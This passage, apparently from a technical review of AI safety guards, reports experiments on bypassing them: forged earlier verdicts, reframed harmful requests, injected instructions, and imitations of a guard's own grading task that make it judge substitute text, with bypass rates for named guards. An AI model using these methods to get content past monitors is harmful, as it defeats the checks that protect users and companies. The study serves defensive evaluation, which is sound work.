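|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% (27%) | 97% (0%) | 62% (0%) | 0.7 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% (15%) | 95% (0%) | 64% (0%) | 4.6 s |
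| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% (17%) | 97% (0%) | 61% (0%) | 3.9 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% (12%) | 98% (0%) | 79% (1%) | 11.1 s |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% (9%) | 98% (0%) | 77% (1%) | 8.7 s |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% (12%) | 98% (0%) | 81% (0%) | 23.9 s |
| Llama Guard 3 | not tested | 30% (9%) | 52% (10%) | not given |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 16% | 64% (5%) | not tested | not given |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 8% | 11% (4%) | not tested | not given |

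The prompted judges and Jev detected nearly all injected tool results with no false alarms, while the trained guards missed between a third and nine tenths of them. Much of this gap probably comes from what these guards learned to detect and how large they are, so the result doesn't show that training a classifier is a waste of effort.

Prompt Guard 2 gave almost every injected text a score far below 0.5, with a median of 0.002, so it would have flagged nothing at the shared threshold. Li and colleagues instead set its threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on clean texts, aiming for a 1% false positive rate, but so many clean texts had the same score that the actual rate was 4 to 5%. Meta restricted this guard to explicit attempts to override a model's instructions, whereas InjecAgent's original attacks are plain requests for a harmful action. Llama Guard 3's categories cover harmful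 content, and an instruction to transfer money may not fall under them.

More suitable training closes much of the gap. Before any extra training, the larger Prompt Guard 2 in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) already ranked injections well, with an AUC of 0.93, but its threshold was badly set. One pass of fine-tuning on the kind of attack the study tested brought its detection rate to 87.6% and its false positive rate to 0.05% on 8,002 held-out texts. Two more passes raised the detection rate to 92.9%, but also raised the false positive rate to 4.7%.

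The general models' success also depends partly on their size and prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller general model, as a judge of indirect injections. With a plain prompt, it detected 11.0% of them. Naming indirect injection in the prompt raised this to 23.5%, and three worked examples raised it to 46.0%. Telling the model that it was a security analyst raised detection to 93.0%, but it then flagged 18.9% of benign texts overall and 91.1% of the benign emails in one dataset. Li and colleagues used different texts, so these figures are not directly comparable with Llama Guard 3's 30%, but they suggest that a prompted judge of about Llama Guard 3's size would not have done reliably better.

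A judge model's robustness to attack also depends on its prompt. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* cites a benchmark of 12 models in which changing the prompt template alone changed robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A result for GPT-6 Astra as a judge may therefore not hold with a different prompt.

The GLM judges did best at detecting phishing, at 77 to 81%, compared with 61 to 64% for Jev and the two GPT models. Some of that difference may come from the threshold. At 0.5, Jev and the GPT models raised no false alarms on 100 legitimate emails, so a lower threshold might catch more phishing while adding few false alarms.

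### Verdicts that change by themselves

To measure how stable the verdicts were, Li and colleagues sent each clean moderation and phishing case to the systems twice more. The five prompted judges changed their action on 4.8 to 8.6% of repeats in moderation and 1.5 to 5.2% in phishing detection. (The paper's summary gives a range of 4.0 to 8.6%, which excludes the steadier GLM results on phishing.) Jev changed its action on 1.0% of repeats in moderation and none in phishing detection. Of these two tasks, Llama Guard 3 was tested only on phishing detection, where it also changed none.

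*Typed Decision Models* reports other studies in which Jev was similarly stable, including one in which 4 of 510 labels changed on a repeat. Jev is not deterministic, though. Its severity score changed on 75% of repeated moderation calls, but rarely by enough to cross a threshold.

An attacker may get a blocked email past an unstable judge by sending it again, because the verdict can change. If one email has a 5% chance of passing, 20 copies have a 64% chance that at least one gets through. Most emails have a chance of passing much closer to 0% or 100%, so resending mainly helps with borderline ones.

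Instability also makes attacks look more successful than they are. If a judge flags a borderline item half the time, it may flag the item in the initial run without an attack, and the item would then have an even chance of passing a second run, even without an attack. This inflates the prompted judges' bypass rates by an unknown amount and hardly affects Jev. The repeat figures above can't correct for this precisely, because they count any change of action, such as from block to review. A better correction would be to resend the flagged items without an attack and count only those that pass.

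### Commands and reframings

Willison expected in 2022 that an attacker could tell a checking model to report that nothing was wrong. This rarely worked on the moderation task. Li and colleagues tried three direct instructions or false clearances and three self-justifications, such as claiming to be a researcher. None of the six bypassed more than 1% of Jev's flags or 6% of any prompted judge's flags. That 6% is about five requests, some of which may be noise. An order to ignore the question got no request past any system.

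Adding a command to an injection can make it less effective. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) rebuilt 510 InjecAgent cases as choices for Jev. The original attacks made Jev choose the attacker's action in 1.8% of cases. Adding an order to ignore earlier instructions lowered the average probability of that action by 0.032. Letting an attacker revise each text 24 times, with Jev's probabilities as feedback, raised the success rate only to 3.5%.

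One reframing worked far better on the moderation task. It kept the harmful request word for word and added a sentence asking only for a general explanation of why someone might do such a thing. It bypassed 56% of GPT-6 Astra's flags, 54% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, 15 to 28% of the GLM judges' and 9% of Jev's. The 95% intervals for Jev (3 to 15%) and GPT-6 Astra (44 to 67%) are far apart, so the two clearly differ, but Jev's interval overlaps those of two GLM judges.

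But passing such a message may be correct. One of the questions was how much harm could result if the assistant complied, and explaining why people commit a crime does little harm. Li and colleagues suggest that the prompted judges scored the answer the message requested, while Jev scored the harmful request inside it. Which score was right depends on whether the protected model would explain only the motives or also give the method, and the experiment did not record its replies. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by specifying in the guard's question whether to score the requested answer or the harmful request inside the message.

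The gap between 9% and 56% also overstates Jev's lead. In a follow-up, one part of the added sentence produced the whole effect on the prompted judges by itself. It got nothing past Jev, but it lowered Jev's mean severity score from 2.53 to 2.23, towards the threshold of 2.0. Jev also flagged 27% of benign requests, while the prompted judges flagged 9 to 17%. A guard that flags more readily will resist attacks that try to make it pass something. Testing whether Jev is more robust would require setting all the systems to the same false positive rate before attacking them.

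Seven of Jev's 79 flagged requests passed under the reframing. In all seven, its confidence in the severity score was below 0.7, so an application that sends uncertain verdicts to a person would have caught them. Those reviews take time, which attackers can deliberately use up. Adding a different sentence to benign requests raised the share that the GLM judges did not pass from 9–12% to 19–31%.

The researchers also let an attacker try up to eight times on each of the 50 requests closest to a system's threshold, adding phrases that had worked elsewhere. The attacker succeeded on 5 requests against Jev and 11 against GPT-6 Astra, a gap that could be chance. The comparison also favours Jev because most of the phrases came from attacks on general models. Jev's speed helps the attacker, since the search took about 200 seconds and $0.05 against Jev and 1,600 seconds against GPT-6 Astra. *JevAdvBench*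 (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger search and reversed 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions, compared with 0.17% when the same requests were repeated unchanged, so the low rates here are not an upper limit.

Li and colleagues made an error that could also mislead others who test guards. They used a language model to translate the harmful requests into Chinese, and at first Jev seemed far more robust to the translations than the prompted judges, with a bypass rate of 8% compared with 23 to 38%. They then found that the translating model had silently refused 43% of the requests. Once they had real translations of all 100, every judge had a bypass rate between 8 and 14%.

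### False evidence

A forged verdict is text made to look like the result of an earlier safety check. It contains no instructions, so a guard that ignored every instruction in the content could still be misled. Jev accepts structured records as well as plain text, and a structured record is a natural place for an attacker to put a forged verdict.

In moderation, none of the eight forgeries of this kind got a flagged request past Jev, but with only 79 flagged requests, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. The prompted judges received the same forgeries as text and let through at most 9%. In phishing detection, one set of false check results got 19% of flagged emails past Jev, and a forged verdict from an earlier moderation service got 24% past it. Combining the two got 29% past Jev, 33% past GPT-6 Astra, 28% past GPT-5.6 Sol and 8 to 11% past the GLM judges. Fields that only claimed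 authority, such as an administrator's approval, got 3 to 5% past Jev.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of task. Moderation checks a request against a rule, and a harmful request is still harmful whatever an earlier check concluded. Phishing detection weighs the sender, links, urgency and tone together, so a genuine result from an earlier spam check would be good evidence. The guard mistakenly accepts such evidence from the sender it is checking. The attack is therefore a form of evasion, and the natural fix is for the application to keep its own check results separate from anything a sender can write.

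With the combined forgery, about 56 of 100 phishing emails get past Jev, 57 past GPT-6 Astra and 25 to 31 past the GLM judges. These totals include emails that the guards miss without any attack, which account for 38 of Jev's 56. A company choosing among these systems for this task would gain more from better detection of phishing that contains no forgery than from greater resistance to forgeries.

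The explanation rests on a single judgement-based task with emails from one English-language corpus. A second such task, perhaps detecting fraudulent invoices, would be a good test of it.

### The same statement with opposite effects

Llama Guard 3, a trained classifier, had the highest bypass rate in the study. When the attacker added a false statement that the email was only an example for training, Llama Guard 3 missed 62% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged. With the same statement, Jev missed none of the emails it had flagged, and the prompted judges missed 0 to 28% of theirs. Llama Guard 3 always gave the same answer when an email was repeated, so random variation does not explain the result.

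Llama Guard 3 had flagged 52 of the 100 phishing emails, and 62% of those is about 32 emails. The Wilson interval is 48 to 74%, so the effect is clearly large. Including the 48 emails it had already missed, about 80 of the 100 got through.

Still, Meta did not train this guard to detect phishing. Llama Guard classifies messages in a conversation by whether their content is harmful, and a user who shares an example of phishing for a training course is doing nothing wrong. If the statement were true, "safe" might be the right label under Llama Guard's policy. But in an email that a mail filter checks, the statement comes from the sender and is false. The guard also flagged 10% of legitimate emails before any attack, which suggests that it was already unreliable at detecting phishing.

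A similar statement had the opposite effect on Prompt Guard 2, raising its detection rate on injected tool results from 66% to 100%. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on injections treats a comment about the input as a sign of an attack.

The adjusted threshold makes this result less impressive. If half the injected texts scored 0.002 or less and the guard still flagged about two thirds of them, its threshold must have been around 0.002 or lower. Nearly any unusual sentence might raise a text's score above that. To find out whether the statement helped the guard tell injected texts from clean ones or merely raised all its scores, one would also have to add the statement to clean tool results and count the false alarms.

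One trained guard became less likely to flag text and the other more likely, but on different tasks. The two guards also differ in size by a factor of almost a hundred, in architecture (one is generative, the other an encoder) and in training data. The prompted judges differ from both guards in all these respects and in their developers' safety training. They also had to write out their probabilities, which may have made them look less robust than they are. The results therefore describe these products well but cannot isolate the effect of training a model only to classify.

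A cleaner experiment would compare two versions of the same pretrained model. Researchers would prompt the instruction-tuned version to act as a judge, fine-tune the base version on labelled emails, set both to the same false positive rate, and attack both with equal effort. Until someone does this, if a vendor calls its guard "purpose-built", buyers have reason to ask what it was trained to detect, and then to test it on their own application's task.

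### Limiting a general model to a label

A developer can limit a general model to a classifier's output by accepting only a label from it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested how much this protects a model that reads security logs. These logs record attacks on a company's servers, and the attackers write part of them, because the web address they request or the username they try goes straight into the log and then into the model's input.

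In this May 2026 study, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, read 200 synthetic log entries in each condition, 120 of them malicious. The researchers added one of four kinds of text to every malicious entry and recorded the suppression rate, the share of these entries that the model labelled benign. They tested four setups. The naive setup used a bare prompt with no protection. The structured setup marked each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The sanitised setup also removed likely injection phrases. The constrained setup was the structured one with the output limited to a label.

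| Defence | Direct command | False claim of authority | Imitation of trusted output | Text disguised as encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0% | 68% | 17% | 0% |
| Structured | 0% | 15% | 17% | 0% |
| Sanitised | 0% | 22% | 22% | 0% |
| Constrained | 0% | 33% | 16% | 0% |

The constrained row differs from the structured row only in limiting the output, so comparing the two shows the effect of that limit. With the limit, suppression for the false claim of authority rose from 15% to 33%, or from about 18 entries to 40, and the Wilson intervals (10 to 22% and 26 to 42%) do not overlap. For the imitation of trusted output, the limit made no real difference.

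Restricting a language model's output to two labels does not help, because the model reads the whole input, including any injected text, before it assigns a probability to either label. The restriction divides both probabilities by their sum, which leaves their ratio unchanged. If the attacker's text has made "benign" more likely than "malicious", "benign" will still be more likely after the restriction.

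It is less clear why the restriction made things worse. Pandey and Bhujang note that it acts after the model has read the false claim, but the same is true of structured prompting alone, which did better. The restriction may have removed cautious answers. Suppose the model gives "suspicious" a probability of 0.45, "benign" 0.30 and "malicious" 0.25. With all three labels available, it answers "suspicious", and a person looks at the entry. With only "benign" and "malicious" available, it answers "benign". The paper lists all three labels in its method but calls the choice binary in its results, so it is unclear whether this happened. The possibility is still a good reason to give a guard a label for doubtful cases and to treat that label as a flag for human review.

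Limiting the output helped more when the model's task was to write. Pandey and Bhujang also had the model summarise entries and recommend responses. Imitations of trusted output corrupted 75% of summaries with structured prompting and 38% when the model had to use a template. Averaged over the four attacks, the restriction cut the attack success rate from 31% to 16% for summaries and from 13% to 8% for recommendations, but for labels the rate rose from 8% to 12%. Restricting output prevents errors that are possible in free text, so it helps less with a guard, whose verdict is not free text.

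Direct commands suppressed no malicious entries, which agrees with what Li and colleagues found on newer models. But a simulated analyst that Pandey and Bhujang built from earlier published results predicted that such commands would suppress 92% of malicious entries under the naive prompt. A developer who tests a guard only with orders to ignore its instructions may therefore get a perfect score but learn little about its resistance to other attacks. However, the results come from one small model and artificial logs, and the attackers could not revise their texts after seeing the model's answers.

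In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) later attacked a stronger model, made by OpenAI, through two interfaces. They got the wrong answer they wanted in 88.2% of attempts when the interface allowed only fixed answers, and in 76.5% through ordinary chat. The interfaces also differed in their prompts and in how precisely they reported probabilities, so restricting the answers may not have caused the gap, but it clearly did not protect the model.

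The reliability of the company's email guard therefore depends on how it interprets the email. A developer can influence this through the input's layout and through training.

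## Writing the guard's input so that content cannot replace the task

Before a generative guard can check the delivery notice, a program has to assemble the guard's input. The program joins the company's policy, a question, a label for the content and the email, then converts everything into one sequence of tokens. Only labels separate the policy, the question and the email in that sequence, and if the labels are ordinary text, an email can contain the same labels.

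Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard that Mistral released in August 2026, takes a fixed system message followed by a user message with three labelled fields: an instruction that sets how strict to be, a yes-or-no question, and the document to judge (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, *Shieldstral*, 2026). The model reads everything in one pass, and the score comes from its probabilities for "yes" and "no". The calculation includes no record of who wrote which tokens. If the document being judged contains a second question and a second document under matching labels, the input holds two complete tasks, and only the model's training can make it answer the real one.

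Shieldstral's training probably didn't teach it to tell the developer's question from an imitation inside the document. Each example in the paper contains one question and one document, so a model can get every example right by answering whichever question came last. Calvi and colleagues also varied the wording of the instructions and questions, and the layout of conversations inside the document, so the guard could handle different developers' phrasing. That variety may make the guard more likely to accept an attacker's imitation, though they did not test this.

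### Where the guard gets its task

Guards differ in how much of their task arrives in the same prompt as the content. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard take a policy that the developer supplies at run time. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard normally use a fixed category list, but that list is still text in the prompt, alongside the conversation.

An encoder receives only the content. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes Meta's first Prompt Guard as detecting direct jailbreaks and third-party text that contains instructions. Training fixed these two classes in the model's weights, so its input contains no question or category list for an email to imitate. A forged task therefore seems unable to make an encoder grade the wrong text, but this is an inference from the design, since the main experiments on target substitution included no encoder.

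### Commands and substitute tasks

Those experiments are Kanwat's, from October 2026. The main one started with 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and kept the 75 that Shieldstral scored above 0.9 before any text was added. The attacker could add text to a request but had to leave the original intact and readable, and could not see the scores. Kanwat fixed the procedure and the predictions before running the test.

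An instruction to disregard the text above it cleared none of the 75 requests (95% interval 0 to 5%). Harmless filler of about the same length also cleared none. Content imitating a complete grading task, with its own question and a harmless text to grade, cleared all 75 (95% interval 95 to 100%) and lowered the median score from 0.986 to 0.016. Incomplete imitations cleared at most 9%.

Adding the instruction to the complete imitation lowered its success rate to 92%. If the guard had been obeying the attacker, an explicit order should have raised it. Lowering the threshold would not have helped the developer much, because 84% of the attacked requests scored below 0.1.

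The 100% figure comes from one set of blatant requests and one substitute text. On a more varied set of 300 items from six sources, with substitutes drawn from a pool, the same kind of imitation got 70.9% past the guard. The lower figure is probably a better estimate of an attacker's success rate with a single unrefined attempt.

Kanwat proposes that the guard grades the last complete task in its input. If so, the verdict should depend on the text the attacker supplies for grading. In a comparison on 39 requests, the guard cleared all of them when that text was harmless and none when it was harmful. The attack was otherwise the same, so the guard was not simply following the attacker's instructions.

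A larger test used 150 requests and 40 substitute texts, whose scores on their own ranged from 0 to 1. Substitutes that scored below 0.1 cleared 98% of requests, and those above 0.9 cleared none. The rank correlation between a substitute's own score and its success was −0.84, with an interval of −0.93 to −0.67. (A rank correlation compares two orderings and is −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other.)

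The harm in the original request still affects the guard's verdict somewhat. One substitute scored only 0.03 by itself, but it got only a third of the 39 requests past the guard, and the median score for request and substitute together was 0.71. Kanwat had also predicted that success would never rise as the substitutes became more harmful, and the results did not fully match this prediction.

That substitute also spoiled one of the planned tests. Kanwat had chosen it in advance as the harmful one, but the guard scored it as nearly harmless, so the evidence from truly harmful substitutes on Shieldstral comes from the other comparisons. Anyone repeating the experiment should first score each substitute on its own.

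Kanwat also looked for the mechanism inside the model using activation patching, which means copying internal values from the model's run on one input into its run on another and checking whether the verdict changes to match. Copying values at the final position in the last six of the model's 26 layers changed at least 99% of verdicts, which shows only that the model's answer can be read there. Copying values at the forged labels changed at most 3%, but the labels were the same words in both inputs, so there may have been little to transfer. Kanwat did not try the positions of the request or the substitute. The patching is therefore uninformative about substitution, and the evidence for substitution comes from how the guard behaves.

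### Five guards

Kanwat then built a benchmark with 52 families of attack, where each family is one combination of structural choices, and ran it on five guards. The table below shows bypass rates, measured on 113 to 536 flagged items per guard. The last two columns each show the rate for the strongest attempt of their type.

| Guard | Strongest of 52 families | Imitation of the guard's own task | Instruction only | Harmful substitute |
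|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 99.2% | 71.7% | 7.0% | 13.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 100% | 100% | 2.9% | 11.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 100% | 73.6% | 20.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 93.4% | 81.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 100% | 71.7% | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Kanwat picked the strongest family for each guard after seeing the results, so those rates are higher than a single planned attempt would achieve. The next column avoids this problem because Kanwat settled on that attack before the test runs, after revising the Qwen3Guard version on training data. But a real attacker can also try every family on a private copy and send only the best one, because all five guards have downloadable weights.

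The best results on the two guards are close, but many more families worked on Llama Guard 3. There, 44 of the 52 cleared more than half of the flagged items, compared with 8 on Qwen3Guard. An attacker who knows little about the guard would have a much harder time with Qwen3Guard.

Instructions alone cleared at most 7.0% of flagged items on four guards. On ShieldGemma they cleared 20.2%, contradicting Kanwat's prediction that no guard would exceed 10%. Substitution also explains ShieldGemma's results less well than any other guard's. One forged layout cleared 84.3% of the items ShieldGemma had flagged when the substitute was harmful and 83.3% when it was harmless, which suggests evasion instead.

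Llama Guard 3 is vulnerable partly because the last text in its input has too much influence on its verdict. Adding harmless text after the request, with no imitation of a task, changed the verdict to safe for 41.2% of the items it had flagged, compared with 4.3% for Shieldstral. Harmful substitutes still worked far less often than harmless ones, which suggests that much of the remaining weakness comes from the model judging the substitute instead of the original request.

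Subverting Qwen3Guard took a fuller imitation than subverting the other guards. In a small probe of 40 flagged items, imitating only the conversation cleared 5, while imitating the entire task, including the policy and category list, cleared all 40. Length doesn't explain this result, because filler as long as the full imitation cleared only 4.7% on the main test set.

The templates of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard also include an instruction to assess only the last user message. If the content contains what looks like a newer user message, a guard that assesses it is roughly following that instruction. The instruction is partly at fault, which is a good reason for developers to read a guard's template before putting untrusted text into it.

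All of this comes from one very recent study by a single author. The controlled test on 75 requests covers only one guard and one English collection of short texts. Four of the five guards in the benchmark have 3 billion parameters or fewer, and Kanwat did not compare sizes within a model family, so larger versions may behave differently. Kanwat measured success only at the guard and did not try the attacks through retrieved documents or tool results, the kind of route an email would take to an assistant. The basic finding seems likely to hold because harmless and harmful substitutes performed so differently on most of the guards, but the exact rates could easily change.

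### A separate system role

Each message to a chat model has a role, such as system, developer or user, and companies train the models to follow the system message when a user message conflicts with it. The obvious fix therefore seems to be putting the policy in the system message and the content in a user message, as OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends. But the guide's template for a written policy ends with a slot for the content, so a developer who filled it in literally would put the policy and content in the same message.

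Kanwat kept the roles separate when testing gpt-oss-safeguard, and the attack still worked. The content imitated the structure that separates messages, so a single user message seemed to contain a new policy and a new text to judge. This cleared 71.7% of flagged items (interval 65 to 79%) without any instruction to ignore the original. In an earlier check on 30 requests, forged structure cleared 28 when the substitute text was harmless and none when it was harmful, so this guard does seem to have judged the substitute. Simpler imitations that ignored the role format cleared only 2 to 13%. The attacker had to copy the guard's format more closely, but OpenAI publishes it.

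A ranking of roles determines which of two conflicting commands the model should follow. But a substitute task doesn't have to conflict with the developer's command, because it can repeat the developer's question and change only the text to grade. A guard could therefore rank every command correctly and still judge the wrong text.

*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a test of how well OpenAI's guard models resist conflicting commands. The system message forbids a certain phrase unless a secret condition is met, and the user message tries to make the model say it anyway. Higher scores mean better resistance. Both guards scored lower than the general models they came from. The 20-billion-parameter guard scored 0.512, compared with 0.639 for gpt-oss-20b, and the larger guard scored 0.728, compared with 0.780 for gpt-oss-120b.

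So on this test, training a model to classify was associated with weaker resistance to commands. If narrower training made a model harder to hijack, we would expect the opposite. OpenAI says more research is needed to explain the result. The pattern has exceptions. For example, the larger guard was better than its general model at keeping its system prompt secret, scoring 0.993 compared with 0.832.

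These scores describe the guards in a chat setting, which OpenAI does not recommend. They are not bypass rates, so a score of 0.512 does not mean that about half of all injected emails would get through. When the 20-billion-parameter guard classified content in Kanwat's benchmark, instructions alone led it to clear at most 6.2% of flagged items. In the check on 30 requests, a direct order to give the "safe" answer cleared 6, but with so few requests the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 37%.

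Further training can improve a model's handling of such conflicts. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 Mini's score on conflicts between system and user messages rose from 0.84 to 0.95 in a version trained to follow a stricter instruction hierarchy, or ranking of roles. Such training should help against hijacking, but it may not ensure that a guard grades the right text. Shieldstral already ignored the attacker's instruction on all 75 requests and still graded the wrong text each time.

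### Marking where the content ends

Escaping, a standard protection for databases, did not protect Shieldstral, although Kanwat had expected it to. With the brackets around labels escaped, the attack still got 88% of requests cleared. Stripping out labels left the rate at 91%, and enclosing the content in a one-time marker left it at 93%. Adding a sentence to the policy to warn the guard about injected instructions made no difference.

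The guard differs from a database, which accepts only an exact syntax. Kanwat tried seven styles of label, and each got at least 83% of requests cleared, while the same words without labels cleared none. The guard evidently responds to anything that looks enough like a label, so a developer cannot write a complete list of what to escape. The one-time marker presumably fails because Shieldstral was not trained to treat such a marker as a boundary.

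Reserved tokens are stronger markers because an attacker can't produce them by typing text. Kanwat put a pair of them around the content without retraining the guard, and the bypass rate on a varied set of attacks went from 75.0% to 76.8%. A boundary that can't be forged doesn't help if the model hasn't learned what it means. Training Shieldstral on such attacks helped far more, though a search guided by the guard's score still got past the trained version.

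Secrecy doesn't help much either. An attacker who did not know the developer's question could still clear every request on Shieldstral.

A program can also refuse any content that contains something like a label. Kanwat's version of this check missed 23.2% of the same varied set of attacks, all of which used labels that its list did not cover. Together, the check and the guard flagged 58.6% of a set of harmless structured texts, such as forms, lists of questions and chat logs. Business email is full of forms and quoted conversations, so the false alarms would probably be a bigger problem for the company than the missed attacks.

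With very little effort, developers can set a tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, to treat a control marker typed in the content as ordinary characters. Kanwat found that this setting worked completely for Shieldstral and Llama Guard 3, but that an attacker could still produce 12 of Qwen3Guard's 26 added tokens and 242 of ShieldGemma's 249. Developers should check which tokens the content can still produce and avoid using any of them as a boundary.

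A developer can also word the question to cover everything the application will pass on, instead of the last message or "the document". This would remove the ambiguity in the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard templates. Kanwat did not measure how much this would help, and it may not help much, since the other rewordings failed.

### What a flexible policy costs

The results for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard suggest that replacing a run-time policy with a fixed category list doesn't solve the problem. Their lists are normally fixed, and attackers could still imitate the task around them. Llama Guard 4, which also has no developer-written policy, cleared all 29 flagged requests in a small check, although Kanwat could not rule out that the forged text had broken the service's message format. A company that gives up its own policy but keeps the task in the prompt loses flexibility without gaining much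 protection from substitution. To remove the exposure, it would have to take the task out of the input, as an encoder does.

Fixed labels have a real drawback. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) points out that text suitable for a security research tool may do harm on a mental-health service. A classifier with fixed labels gives that text the same label in both places. OpenAI adds that such a classifier is not given the policy itself and has to infer it from labelled examples.

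Calvi and colleagues tried to measure the benefit of this flexibility using test questions that their guard had not seen in training. On questions about physical harm, four guards that accept a run-time policy had F1 scores of 87.4 to 94.2%, and six with fixed categories had scores of 47.0 to 70.4%. On political harm, the run-time-policy guards scored 90.6 to 93.4%, and the fixed-category guards scored 1.0 to 68.4%.

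The benchmark comes from Shieldstral's developers, and its design favours guards like theirs. Many of its negative examples contain a different but related kind of harm. For example, a text about a kidnapping should get the answer "no" when the question concerns physical violence. If positive and negative examples were equally common, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 67%. A company that wants to block every kind of harm gains little from a guard that can tell related harms apart. This ability matters more to the company with the delivery notice, which wants to block invoice requests from unknown senders but allow those from its accountants.

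A written policy does not guarantee better accuracy either. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A guard that reads a written policy is most useful when the rules change often or the company has few examples to train on.

Following a policy also takes some ability to follow instructions, and Shieldstral's developers added more of it by blending the weights of their fine-tuned models with those of a general instruction-tuned model, which received a weight of 0.1. The blend raised the F1 score on unfamiliar policies from 61.1% to 65.3% for a version trained only on public data, but made almost no difference for the version that also learned from generated examples. Shieldstral still ignored the attacker's command on all 75 requests, so instruction-following ability did not by itself make it easy to command,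 though it had trouble telling which text was the task.

A company can have both an encoder and a policy-reading guard check every email, and block any email that either one flags. An attacker then needs a single text that gets past both, but the company also gets the false alarms of both. OpenAI instead uses small classifiers to decide which content its reasoning model should examine, which saves a lot of computation. If a company filtered email this way, a malicious email that the small classifier missed would never reach the reasoning model, so an attacker would have to fool only the classifier.

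## Testing the guard with adversarial inputs

An encoder such as Prompt Guard 2 does not follow instructions and has no task description that an email could imitate. To get the delivery notice past it, an attacker has to rely on evasion, which means altering the text so that the encoder misclassifies it.

### A boundary that an attacker can search

At a threshold of 0.5, an encoder flags an email if z, the weighted sum behind its score, is above 0 and clears it if z is below 0. Texts with z equal to 0 form the decision boundary. Every classifier, instruction-tuned or not, has a decision boundary because it has to flag some texts and clear others.

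Suppose the delivery notice scores 0.80, so its z is ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39. Each change of wording moves z up or down, and the attacker needs changes that together lower it by more than 1.39 but still leave a request the assistant will act on. Developers fit the boundary to a training set, and there are far more ways to ask for invoices than any training set contains, so some of them very probably fall on the wrong side of the boundary. The search in *JevAdvBench* reversed nearly half of Jev's correct decisions, even though Jev writes no text.

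The speed of such a search depends on what the attacker can see. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how a small change anywhere in the input would affect z. With score-only access, the attacker can send texts and read their scores. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the verdicts. If a new wording lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.75, a score-only attacker knows it helped and can build on it, while a label-only attacker sees a flag both times. Nasr and colleagues point out that a search with only success or failure as feedback is essentially random.

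White-box access probably helps an attacker less with text than with images. An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly but can only change text by whole tokens, and the ideal small change may not correspond to any word. Nasr and colleagues call gradient methods for text unreliable and generally recommend searches that rewrite the text directly. An attacker therefore probably gains more from seeing a text guard's score than from having its weights.

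An attacker who has the guard's weights can see its scores. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 and score as many drafts as they like, even if the company's mail server returns no scores or verdicts. If the company uses a closed guard and silently drops flagged mail, an outside sender has less than label-only access, because they may never learn whether a message was flagged. Hiding scores and verdicts from senders is easy and worth doing, but it doesn't help much if the attacker can open an account with the same vendor.

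*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that adaptive attackers with full knowledge of existing jailbreak detectors reduced those detectors' detection rates to near zero.

### From a general assistant to a guard

An attacker with no access to the guard can build a text against another model and hope that it transfers. Researchers use "transfer" for several things that need separate evidence. A text built against a general assistant may also pass a guard, and a text built against an open guard may pass a closed one. Even a text that passes the guard may not work on the protected model.

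*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known result on transferring attacks from assistants to guards. The study attacked systems that use test-time scaling, in which a system generates several answers to a request and selects one. The researchers took harmful requests from AdvBench and rewrote each one with an automated search that ran for 25 rounds, with 32 candidates per round, without using a guard. They then sent the resulting prompts to Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and two OpenAI moderation services. Prompts built on Llama 3.1 8B got past the four guards about 82% of the time on average.

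The 82% clearance rate is not a bypass rate, because the paper doesn't report how many of the original requests each guard flagged. Assuming the rewriting never caused a guard to flag a request it had missed, the bypass rate would be about 81% if the guards originally flagged 95% of the requests, and 64% if they flagged half. The missing baseline matters most for OpenAI's text moderation service, which cleared more prompts than the other three guards and may have missed many of the original requests too. The attack probably transferred substantially, but the paper's data don't show how much.

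It is also unclear why the attacks transferred. The search may have found a weakness that assistants and guards share, or the rewriting may have disguised the requests so well that any reader would struggle to spot the harm. Sending the guards an unoptimised paraphrase of each request would help distinguish these explanations.

Prompts found by searching against Llama 3.1 8B, the hardest target, were the most effective against the guards. With the system choosing the best of eight answers, the attack succeeded on 46.5% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 97.6% against Mistral 7B and 99.5% against Qwen3 8B. Nahin and colleagues suggest that a resistant model forces the search to find stronger prompts. A tester who tests a guard with prompts transferred from an easily fooled model will therefore probably overrate the guard.

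An attack carried over from a general model can also backfire. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) added a short note to each of about 210 malicious inputs, claiming to the classifier that the content was verified safe. The guards were two encoders, Prompt Guard 2 and a detector from Protect AI, and a prompted judge built on Qwen2.5 7B.

| Guard | Missed without the note | Missed with the note | Newly missed | Newly caught |
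|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 70.8% | 80.9% | 31 | 10 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 55.7% | 4.3% | 0 | 108 |
| Protect AI | 68.1% | 18.6% | 0 | 104 |

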